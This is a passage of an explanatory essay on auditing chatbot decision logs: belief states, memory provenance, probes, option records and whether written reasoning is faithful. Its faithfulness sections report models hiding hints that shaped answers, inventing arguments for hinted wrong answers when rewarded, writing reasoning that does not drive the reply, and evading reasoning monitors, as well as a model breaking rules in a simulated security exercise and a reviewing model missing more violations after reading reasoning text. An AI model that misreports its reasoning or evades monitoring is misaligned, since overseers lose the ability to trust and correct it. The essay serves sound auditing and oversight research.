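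Cui and Lin tested the teacher and the student on 150 dialogues kept out of the training data, with 1,054 turns in total. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for the real ranking, 0 for the other five), averaged over the six rankings. Zero is perfect, and giving every ranking one sixth scores 5/36, or about 0.139. The teacher scored 0.085 and the student 0.114. A much larger model with 70 billion parameters, prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.194, which is worse than giving equal probabilities. That model doesn't write probabilities, so Cui and Lin asked it five times at each turn and used the share of votes. Five votes only allow steps of 0.2, and I would guess that this explains some of its worse score.

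The student scores better than guessing, but Cui and Lin go too far in calling its beliefs well calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.725, but the ranking it rated most likely was correct on only 51.8% of turns. Anyone reading those confidence figures in a log would think the student's beliefs were much more reliable than they were.

Updating the belief one message at a time, the textbook way to use Bayes' rule, failed. When the model scored only the newest message and the code multiplied the results together, the belief state was worse than equal probabilities at every setting tested, and it deteriorated as the dialogue went on. The teacher does better because the model rereads the whole dialogue at each turn. This makes the evidence for a belief awkward to log, because it consists of every message so far and no single message accounts for a rise in probability. The paper's formula also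 multiplies in the previous turn's probabilities, and if the code does the same, it counts the early messages repeatedly.

Cui and Lin could sort the student's mistakes because the belief had its own field. For each of 181 turns that contained a decision, they checked whether the ranking the student rated most likely was true, and whether the planner would have picked the same action from the student's own belief state.

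| Student's belief | Action fits the belief | Action does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong | 27 | 38 |

In dialogue 33, the student accepted an offer, as the human negotiator had. Its belief ranked water and firewood in the wrong order, and a planner using that belief would have rejected the offer. The action did no harm, and nobody reading the transcript would suspect a mistake. In dialogue 533, the student's belief had the right ranking, but it still rejected a deal that both the human and the planner accepted. In dialogue 627, a wrong belief led to an offer that made sense only if the belief were true. A script picked these cases, favouring turns where the belief changed the planner's recommendation, so they don't show how common each fault is.

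The student's action fitted its belief on 42% of turns, whether the belief was right or wrong. Cui and Lin then overwrote the student's belief before it chose an action. Putting in the true ranking with full certainty changed the action on 1.5% of turns, and putting in a badly wrong one changed it on 1.8%. The student had apparently learned to write beliefs and choose actions with hardly any connection between them. The teacher can't have this fault, because its planner calculates the action from the belief state. A log entry should therefore show whether software computed the action from the belief or a model wrote both.

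### Belief snapshots in a game of Werewolf

The belief state can also be stored outside the language model. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a party game in which three of the nine players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill a player each night, and by day everyone argues and votes a player out. For each agent, separate software stores the probability that each other player has each role. It updates these probabilities after events such as a vote, a death or a player's claim to be the seer, who can check one player's role each night.

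Each update is the product of three factors: how much weight that type of event carries, whether it is evidence for or against the role, and how credible the agent finds the speaker. The software adds this product to the log-odds of the role, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the role's probability. Gao and colleagues set the factors by hand and do not claim that the resulting probabilities are calibrated. Their method records the belief after every change, along with the event that caused it. A chat system could keep similar entries, such as one recording that acute risk went up at 1:40 a.m. because the memory search returned a particular note.

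The log also records, for every decision, the agent and its role, the prompt version, a summary of the input, the action, and any retries or fallbacks. The game engine keeps the true roles hidden until the game ends. After that, anyone can replay the game from the log and compare what an agent believed at a vote with the true roles. In one batch of 200 games, the agents made 11,724 decisions and the software saved beliefs 82,967 times, about seven times per decision.

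Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games with a single language model. Their main comparison paired 200 games in which the agents saw their belief states with 200 in which they didn't, using the same random seeds. The good side won 39.0% of the games with visible beliefs and 20.5% of the others. Two results from the logs make it doubtful that this happened because the agents read the beliefs and played better. Agents picked the target that their belief state ranked first only about 21% of the time. The good side also won more often when only the werewolves saw beliefs (31.3% of games) than when only the good side did (25.3%), which is hard to explain if beliefs help whoever sees them.

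Gao and colleagues are right to leave the cause open, because they haven't yet run games with shuffled beliefs. Those would show whether the content of the beliefs mattered or whether a section about beliefs in the prompt was enough to change how the agents played. The 21% is also a strict count, since it misses an agent that used its beliefs to rule somebody out. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kind of result in simulated workplace conversations, where a prompting method based on tracking beliefs cut GPT-4o's critical privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. Attention to beliefs can evidently go along with better conduct, but neither result shows that the agent acted on the particular beliefs in the log.

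The Werewolf software can also maintain beliefs without showing them to the agents. If a chat company did the same, its log would contain beliefs that the language model never received, so each entry needs to record whether the model received the belief. Acting against the most probable reading is not always a mistake. Werewolves sometimes vote against a teammate to look innocent, and a chatbot that asks about safety when the estimated probability of acute risk is 0.10 is surely right to do so.

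### When nobody learns the right answer

Both studies score beliefs against known answers. Each CaSiNo negotiator had an assigned ranking, and the game engine records who the werewolves are. There are few possible answers, and they don't change during the game. A chatbot's user has no assigned state to check beliefs against. Someone who writes "I don't see the point" may not know how serious they are, and may feel differently ten minutes later, partly because of the chatbot's reply.

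Later events don't show whether a 0.10 estimate of acute risk was right either. A user who never writes again may be fine, or may have moved to another app. Even a death wouldn't prove that 0.10 was unreasonable at 1:40 a.m., because if the figure is sound, one in ten of the people who get it are at acute risk. A company could check such estimates as a group by gathering the messages that received about 0.10, following up with users who agreed to it, and seeing whether roughly one in ten had been at acute risk. Clinicians could rate the conversations instead, but they would be judging from much the same text as the system.

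Cui and Lin also tested their method on a second set of negotiations, over books, hats and balls. Without further training it scored 0.1335, compared with about 0.167 for equal probabilities on the scale they used there. That is encouraging, but there were again three items and six rankings. They warn that their belief state is a computed quantity and doesn't measure a negotiator's mind. Gao and colleagues call any transfer beyond games a hypothesis about design.

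An auditor can't score the accuracy of a belief in a single open conversation, but some checks still work because they don't require a known correct answer. She can test whether a reply fits the recorded belief, and whether the reply changes when someone overwrites the belief and reruns the system. She can also check whether each recorded change in the belief includes the event behind it.

### Scores, labels and age estimates

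A classifier score is much easier to obtain than a belief state. Developers train the classifier on messages that people have labelled, then compare its score with a threshold to get a label. They can also get a label from the language model's internal activations, using a small trained model called a probe. If the log keeps only the label, auditors can't see how high the score was. The Raines' complaint singles out the flags with the highest scores, which would be impossible if the log recorded only "flagged".

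The number may not be a probability, even though it looks like one. Cui and Lin also trained a model directly on the true rankings. Its top choice was right 45.3% of the time, far above the one in six expected by chance, but its probabilities were so unreliable that its Brier score, 0.163, was worse than that of equal probabilities. Likewise, until someone compares the scores with outcomes, a self-harm score of 0.41 might mean a 41% chance of something, a 5% chance, or nothing in particular. The classifier's version belongs in the entry so that the auditor can find any tests the developers ran on that version.

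A classifier that reads only the current message would also give the invented message 0.41 whether or not memory held an earlier disclosure, while the belief state moved from 0.10 to 0.53. A score alone also doesn't show which words raised it.

Some chat services now estimate whether a user is under 18, and they may store the label with the account and apply different rules for months. A hypothetical estimator flags 80% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users of whom 100 are minors, it flags 80 minors and 45 adults, so 64% of the flagged users are under 18. On a service where only 20 in 1,000 users are minors, the same estimator flags 16 minors and 49 adults, and the figure drops to 25%. The reliability of an entry that reads "under 18, confidence 0.64" therefore depends on how closely the service's users match the ones the developers had in mind, and the entry should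 point to the test that produced the figure.

The evidence field is just as important, because an age estimate might rest on an identity document, an age the user typed, or talk of homework, which also comes from parents and teachers. If these all go into one "age" field, a guess from conversation can overwrite an age from an identity document. A service may hold two ages for one person if it keeps the user's age in memory, as ChatGPT allegedly did in the Raine case, and also runs an estimator. The log should show which age the agent used. Age also needs an unusual expiry rule, because a correct "under 18" becomes false on the user's 18th birthday. If a mother and son share an account, the estimate does not reliably describe either of them.

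### Memories and where they came from

A memory entry usually starts with a language model that reads a conversation and condenses it into a sentence. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, describe what a complete record would hold:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

- *v* is the content, such as "user is looking for work"
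- *a* is the authority, meaning whatever permits the record to influence an action
- *c* is the scope: the users, tools and times for which the agent may use it
- *m* states whether later information may revise or replace it, or whether it fades
- *p* is the provenance, the sources of the record and every step that transformed them
- *r* links the record to the decisions it influenced
- *k* is the type, for instance evidence, a preference or a commitment
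- *τ* is a timestamp

According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems explicitly represent only *v*. The link *r* would be especially useful to an auditor. If the note about the user's sister turns out to be wrong, the auditor can follow *r* to every reply that relied on the note.

The formula has no slot for confidence, although the survey's wider list of things to govern includes it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the evidence behind agents' actions, lists confidence among the details that every memory should carry from the time it is written, along with its source, supporting evidence and update history. It also separates raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. That distinction would have helped in the example of the user's sister. "User's sister had suicidal thoughts in March" is an extracted fact, and "user has a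 family history of depression" is an inference from it. A month later, a careless summary might turn the two into "User has a history of depression", and by then all three look like facts about the user.

The system has to store an entry's provenance when it writes the entry because nobody can reliably work it out afterwards. The user may have deleted the conversation, or the company may have replaced the summarising model. A search of the old messages will find passages that resemble the entry, but they may not be the ones it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that without a recorded source, a later checker can examine only the entry's content. A false entry such as "user has a history of depression" could pass that check because it is plausible.

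Citations can be wrong too. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes a check called DerivAudit for entries that name their sources. A judge first sees only the passages that the writing model cited and decides whether they support the full meaning of the memory. The judge then sees more of the history from before the entry was written, without being told which passages were cited. If only the wider history supports the memory, the memory was sound but its citations were incomplete. If the wider history doesn't support it either, the model invented or overstated something. The check excludes later conversations, which the model couldn't have used, and doesn't treat older memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history. The Bayes example needs this last precaution too. If a note summarizes messages that are still in the conversation, a system that uses the note to set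 the prior and the messages to update it counts the same evidence twice.

It is harder to decide when a memory should expire than when a score should. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents frequently acted on outdated stored information. They also note that correcting an entry often leaves the summaries built on it unchanged. In the invented case, if the user said they had found a job, the agent might update its note about looking for work but keep a summary that describes them as discouraged by the search. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts has no obvious expiry date. It seems better to keep the original date in the entry and let the prior fall over time than to have the agent forget the disclosure on a set day.

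Research has paid much less attention to checking memories than to using them. Ding and colleagues sorted the 435 works by the stages they deal with, and one work can count under several. Retrieval came up in 269 works, writing in 200, audit in 88, and rollback, which means undoing what a bad record caused, in 27. These counts show what researchers work on, not how well any product performs. The survey also finds the work on audit shallow, because if the system didn't store provenance when it wrote a memory, an auditor can inspect what the memory contains today but not how it led to a past reply. The survey's most concrete example is an interface that displays memories as objects, which users can edit to see how the agent's behaviour changes. This helps with future conversations but does little to explain past replies.

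Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created silently, without the user's authorisation. They report from public documentation that people can view and delete saved memories in ChatGPT, ask Microsoft's Copilot what it remembers, and directly edit the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. These controls rarely show where a derived memory came from, though the survey looked only at what the companies publish, and they may keep that information internally. The invented user could open the memory page, find "user feeling discouraged" and delete it without learning which night it came from or which replies it had affected.

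## Do recorded reasons show what the reply depended on?

When Cui and Lin overwrote the belief that their negotiating model had just written, the model's next action hardly ever changed. The logged belief therefore explained almost nothing about the decision recorded beside it. Reasoning text raises the same doubt. Suppose the log for the invented message contains the line "probably worn out by job hunting, but check gently", and the reply suggests a day off from applications. The reply fits the line, but it would fit just as well if the model was going to suggest a day off whatever it wrote first.

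Many researchers treat such text as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought regard it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical AI papers among the 1,000, 16 did so.

A stated reason is *faithful* to the degree that the output depended on it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes its definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, who in 2020 called an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning text can be unfaithful by including something that didn't affect the answer or by omitting something that did. If the day off came from a line in the system prompt about keeping conversations light, the remark about job hunting would have both faults.

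*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in another sense, calling a step faithful if the information available to the agent supports it. The line about job hunting passes that check because memory held a note about looking for work, and it would still pass if the reply had ignored the line. The check is useful because agents also save unsupported guesses to memory and act on them later. But it doesn't show whether the reply depended on the recorded reason.

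### Before the reply, after it, or in summary

A log can hold three kinds of text that look like reasons. One is the reasoning text that the model writes before its reply. The software feeds this text back in while the model writes the rest, so the reply can depend on it but doesn't have to.

An explanation requested after a reply can't have influenced that reply. If an auditor types "why did you suggest a day off?", the model generates another message from the conversation so far. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that language models often give convincing but spurious accounts when asked to explain themselves. If the company has updated the chatbot since the reply, the explanation comes from a different model.

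Some providers show or store a summary in place of the reasoning text. A summary might turn the invented line into "considering the user's job search", which loses both the "probably" and the intention to check. An auditor also can't test a summary by editing it and running the model again, because the model didn't use the summary to produce its reply.

### Changing a premise to see whether the answer moves

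*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information travels from the prompt to the model's chain of thought and then to the answer. Information can also go directly from the prompt to the answer, in which case the answer doesn't depend on the chain of thought. Both routes can leave the same words in the log, so to find out whether the chain of thought was necessary, an auditor has to change it and check whether the answer changes.

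For the invented message, the test would go like this:

1. Take the logged input and the reasoning text up to the line about job hunting.
2. Replace that line with a contradictory one, such as "probably in danger tonight".
3. Let the model continue from there, so that it writes the rest of its reasoning and a new reply.
4. Compare the new reply with the original.
5. Repeat this many times, with the original line as well as with the changed one.

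The repetition matters because the software picks fragments partly at random, so two replies can differ even when nothing has changed. If the reply asks about safety in 6 of 20 runs with the original line and in 17 of 20 with the changed one, the line clearly makes a difference. If the counts are 6 and 7, it makes little or no difference. *Thought Branches* (2025) similarly restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to find the sentences through which a hint shifts the answers.

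Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, ran a version of this test on an agent built on GPT-4o. A separate model inverted the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, and the agent continued from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how similar the new answer was to the old one, from 0 to 1. The score for faithfulness is

φ = 1 − S(a, a\*)

where *a* is the original answer, *a\** the answer after the change and S their similarity. If the change was strong enough that the answer ought to have moved, and the similarity still exceeded a set threshold, the test counted as a violation.

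| Type of question | Similarity of the answers | φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematical logic | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% |

In a question about global warming, the agent had to start from a premise that denied human-induced climate change, yet its answer had a similarity of 0.9698 to its original one. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent writes its reasoning to justify an answer it already has, and calls this "Reasoning Theater".

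That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The agent rewrote every step after the false premise, and by Khanzadeh's account it often identified the contradiction in those later steps and returned to the familiar answer. In such runs the correction appeared in the reasoning text, so they don't show that the agent ignored its reasoning. A fairer count would separate the runs in which the agent openly rejected the planted premise from those in which it accepted the premise but answered as if it hadn't. Only the second kind would be evidence against faithfulness. The score also rewards gullibility, since a chatbot that believed every planted premise would score very well.

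The size of the experiment is unclear too. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but also an audit of 30 reasoning traces with a violation rate of 76.7%. A rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, so the rates in the table can't all come from those 30 traces if each is counted once. The difference between mathematics and the other subjects is still believable, because a model can recall why the climate is warming but usually has to work out a sum.

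### Hints that the text leaves out

Hints allow a cleaner experiment because researchers know what changed the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often made up arguments for them.

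Written steps that leave out a hint can still affect the answer. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, 2025), a model had to say whether one can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. It wrote that the mercury's high viscosity would resist the coin, and answered no. With a hint from a professor, it wrote that mercury offers very little resistance and would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The steps don't mention the professor, but they did change, and the new answer follows from them. Exame reports that, for at least some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning a hint passed by other measures of faithfulness.

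*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 post, describes the same pattern more generally, with hidden information swaying one small choice after another while the text stays plausible. In the invented reply, the stored note about looking for work could likewise lead the model to write "probably worn out" without mentioning the note. An auditor who searched the reasoning text for mentions of the note would then wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

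A mention of a hint in the reasoning also proves little about whether the answer depended on it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), judge models count a mention only if the reasoning relies on the hint, and not if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. That distinction is sensible, but the judges make it by reading the text, so they can tell whether the text presents the hint as a reason but not whether the answer would have changed without it.

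### When a task can't be done without writing

All these hints were easy to take in. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Anthropic's study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, objects that a model can absorb such a hint without writing anything down. A language model can do only so much computation for each fragment of text it produces. If a task needs more, the model has to write down its intermediate results in some form and read them back.

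METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this in August 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, chose mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. In one clue, a programmer's note gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and tried them on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

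In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without reasoning text. A model plausibly hid its working and failed to mention the clue in only three of those runs, and METR isn't certain about them.

This is strong evidence, but it rests on a lenient standard. METR accepts reasoning text that either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out. In one of its examples, where the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model meets the standard if it claims to have seen those numbers in a dream and then correctly calculates 23. The models did not reliably mention the clue itself, even when it was complex. So the text can be right about the calculation and wrong about where the numbers came from. Chatbot audits often dispute the origin of an inference, such as whether a guess about risk came from tonight's message or from an old note about somebody's sister.

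METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning text and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It detected about 99% even with the simplest clues, which the reasoning text often didn't mention. At these error rates, false alarms would still outnumber correct detections if improper replies were rare. If 10 replies in 10,000 depended on something improper, the detector would flag nearly all of them, but also about 380 that didn't. METR also used an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made their reasoning text more likely to reveal that they had.

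Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran a related experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeating a 2025 study that covered only Google's Gemini models. For each model, they picked 60 hard science questions that it could usually answer and added a hint towards a wrong option. Simple hints gave the option in a tag beside the question, while complex hints gave a rule that the model had to compute. They measured how often a model chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint.

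With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always disclosed them. The experiment can't show why the other models stopped following them. They may have been unable to work out the hints, or having to spell them out may have made the models less likely to follow them.

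Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their working even when they could have solved the hint without it. They tested whether each model needed written working by comparing its accuracy on five kinds of puzzle with and without reasoning text. Most models needed it to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. For every combination of model and puzzle type, the model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that training has made writing out the working a habit.

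Training can also weaken this habit. Dhoot and colleagues tested how OLMo-3, an open model, responded to simple hints at four stages of its training. After the stage in which it learned from worked examples, the model often derived the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own conclusion. Although they studied only one model family this way, the result is reason enough to log the exact model version, because a test of one version's reasoning text may not hold for the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was substantially harder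 to monitor than that of its earlier models. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* bases its findings on evasion largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

Most guesses a chatbot makes about its user resemble the simple hints. Connecting a note about job hunting with a weary message takes one small step, and models that write no reasoning text do it routinely. The results from METR and from Dhoot and colleagues give an auditor good reason to trust the recorded reasoning when an agent has planned a series of tool calls or compared symptoms across three weeks of messages, but much weaker reason to trust a line about whether the user seemed to be in danger.

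### When reading the reasons makes an auditor worse

Reasoning text can also lead a reviewer to overlook violations it would otherwise catch. Exame describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of another, GPT-6 Astra, breaking the rules of a simulated security exercise. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning text.

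OpenAI's report on the model doesn't give the number of records in that comparison or a reason for the drop. The two models are closely related and may miss the same problems, and in other experiments the reasoning text helped reviewers notice problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. Investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident had a similar worry about reading the data log before interviewing anyone. An auditor can guard against this with little extra work by judging the actions first, writing down the verdict, and only then reading the reasoning text. If the verdict changes, the auditor can note in the audit report which line changed it.

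### Reading the user's age from a model's activations

If the text is doubtful, an auditor might instead use a probe to read information such as the user's age group from the model's activations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built some of the best-known probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model that is now well out of date. They wanted to show users what the chatbot assumed about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

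To train a probe, they needed conversations in which they already knew the answer. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat invent 13,900 of them, with instructions such as to make sure that the conversation reflected the user's gender. They fed each conversation to Llama-2-Chat, added the words "I think the age of this user is", and copied the model's activations at the last fragment. Each layer of the model supplies 5,120 numbers at that point. A linear probe gives each number a weight, multiplies, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1:

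p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀))

If there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 1, the total would be 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3, and p would be about 0.79. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for, say, adolescents and low for everyone else. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model has an internal picture of its user.

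In October, Garg (2026) asked in *How High Is 0.6?* how much of that accuracy needs a language model. Garg trained simple classifiers on the same invented conversations, using only weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
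| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The accuracy of each of the four probes is within the margin of error of the accuracy obtained from word counts. Classifiers given only the user's messages did about as well as those given the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the simulated users write. When Garg trained the classifiers on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested them on the Llama-2-Chat ones, accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that they had partly learned GPT-3.5's style rather than anything about the user.

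Garg notes that the probe accuracies can neither establish that Llama-2-Chat has an internal picture of the user nor rule one out. The conversations state or strongly suggest the user's age, so a probe could detect it whether the model forms an estimate of age or merely carries the words along. A better test would use conversations in which wording is no help. Garg gives an example using probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 49%, no better than guessing. For age, one could train probes on conversations about school and pensions and test them on conversations that contain only indirect signs.

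Chen and colleagues' 2024 study also tested whether changing the chatbot's activations in the direction a probe had learned would change its replies, and word counts don't explain those results. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult, and had GPT-4 match the two replies to the settings. With their most effective probes, GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions.

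That intervention test gives better evidence than accuracy does, because it shows that pushing the model in this direction can change a reply. It doesn't show that the direction affected any reply the model gave without a push. The probes that steered the model best were also slightly worse at reading it than the others, so a direction that is easier to read doesn't necessarily have more influence on replies.

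An operator who only needs to estimate a user's age could use a word-based classifier, which is far easier to inspect than a probe that reads the model's activations. To record the age the model inferred, the operator should test the probe against such a classifier on the service's own conversations and store the result with the probe's version. The probe also has to run during the reply, before the activations are gone.

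Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that Claude has relevant internal mechanisms that don't show up in its written reasoning, and that the company is developing techniques to observe them. OpenAI is investigating the monitoring of activations alongside visible reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A method that put activations into sentences would be convenient for an auditor, who could read "the user may be at risk" instead of a number. Like a probe, it would need to be compared with a second model that is given only the transcript. If the second model writes much the same sentence, the sentence may describe the conversation and reveal nothing about the first model's internal state.

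### What a log entry may claim

"The model wrote this reason", "this signal was present" and "the reply depended on it" are different claims, and a log that mixes them up will mislead its readers. For the invented message, they might look like this:

| Claim | Entry | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote this reason | "Probably worn out by job hunting, but check gently" | The exact text, the model's version, and whether the text came before the reply, after it or from a summary |
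| This signal was present | Probe for low mood: 0.71 | The probe's version, its accuracy on similar conversations, and how well wording alone does on them |
| The reply depended on it | The reply asked about safety in 6 of 20 runs with the line as written and in 17 of 20 with the line reversed | Repeated runs of the same model, with and without the change |

Software can record the reason and the signal as they occur, but not whether the reply depended on the signal, because one reply doesn't show what the model would have written if the signal had been different. An auditor can add that finding later, and the entry should include the auditor's name, the date and the number of runs. Until then, "stated reason" would be a more accurate field name in the decision record than "reason".

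The finding also covers only the change tested. Removing the line about job hunting may leave the reply unchanged because the stored note leads the model to the same guess, and the auditor would have to remove both to find out. She also needs the version of the model that wrote the reply. If the company has deleted it, nobody can establish what the reply depended on, even if the log contains all of the model's reasoning.

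## How should the options considered and the choice be recorded?

A decision record lists the options considered, but it isn't obvious which options a language model considers. The model gives every possible next token some probability, so almost any reply to a user's message, such as "I don't see the point of any of it any more", could count as an option. But the model had no list of replies to compare, so it could also be said to have considered none.

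### Where the options come from

The clearest case of an option is a draft that the model wrote in full. In some systems, the model writes several replies to the same message, a second model scores them, and the software sends the one with the highest score. Suppose the invented message produces four drafts. The highest-scoring draft suggests a day off and scores 0.71, while another asks about safety and scores 0.68. The software can save all four texts, their scores and the scoring model's version. An auditor can then see that the model drafted a question about safety and that it scored slightly lower, but not why. Four drafts also don't cover everything the model might have said. If one draft in ten would mention a crisis line, a set of four contains no such draft about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In those cases, the crisis line is missing because the model never drafted it, not because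 the system rejected it.

Designers can also fix a list of options in advance, such as carrying on, asking directly, refusing, giving a crisis line and passing the conversation to a person. The program chooses an option and the language model writes a reply to match, so the log only has to copy the list and the choice. But some programs ask the language model to rate how well each option fits, and those ratings are still the model's own account, even though the list is not.

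Plans the model mentions in its reasoning text are weaker evidence, because the reply may not have depended on them. Alternatives it lists when an auditor asks weeks later are weaker still, because the model may not have considered them when it wrote the reply.

Saved drafts and fixed menus are the only records of options that don't depend on the model's own account. The log should therefore label each option with its origin, such as "drafted", "on the menu", "named in reasoning" or "supplied later". Without these labels, an operator could add plausible alternatives that the system never considered.

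### A menu with costs

Suppose the invented chatbot can choose among four actions, and its designers have given each action a harm score under each reading of the message, from 0 for harmless to 100 for the worst outcome. Notifying a contact means messaging somebody the user named in advance. An action's expected harm is the sum of its three scores, each multiplied by the probability of that reading. The last two columns use the two earlier belief states, one for a user with no history and one for a user whose stored memory includes a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

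| Course | Acute risk | Low mood | Figure of speech | Expected cost, no history | Expected cost, earlier disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 | 54.7 |
| Ask directly | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Crisis line at once | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Notify a contact | 5 | 30 | 40 | 31.4 | 17.4 |

For a user with no history, asking has an expected loss of 0.10 × 10 + 0.52 × 1 + 0.38 × 2, or about 2.3. Asking has the lowest expected loss in both columns. Suppose the earlier disclosure came from the misread note about the user's sister, so that the first belief state was the right one. The system would still have asked the same question. An auditor who saw only the belief would probably blame the false memory for the reply. If the log also includes the options and their losses, she can repeat the calculation and find that the error did not change the reply in this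 case.

A false memory could easily change the choice another time. If it had pushed the priors to 0.45 for acute risk, 0.35 for low mood and 0.20 for a figure of speech, the crisis line would have had the lowest expected cost, at 6.7 against 7.0. The costs matter just as much. In the last column, raising the cost of asking somebody at acute risk from 10 to 11 brings the expected cost of asking to 6.3, just above the crisis line's 6.2. The designers can't determine by measurement whether the right cost is 10 or 11, so the log should identify the version of the table and who approved it. A company could also add a cost for replies that make users leave the app, and an auditor would need the table to find that out.

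An option's score may not explain why it was rejected. For example, if the user never named a contact, a rule removes the option of contacting someone before the software compares scores, and the log entry should cite that rule. The log should also record a separate check of whether the reply carried out the chosen option.

### What such a record can answer

Chernov (2026) tested in *Brain API* whether a record of options helps an auditor. Brain API is a software layer that receives a goal, lists the components that could achieve it, removes those that break a rule, ranks the rest and picks one. It saves each choice as a "decision artifact". The artifact is designed to hold the goal, the versions of the rules, the circumstances, the candidates, the selected plan, the rejected candidates with reasons, and the evidence for the ranking.

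Chernov tested Brain API on ten rules from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. For each rule, the library supplies one configuration that complies and one that doesn't, and Brain API had to choose between them. It picked the compliant one in all 20 trials, two for each rule. Chernov then compared Brain API's records with the log of an ordinary admission check, which receives a single configuration and accepts or rejects it.

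| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which component served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

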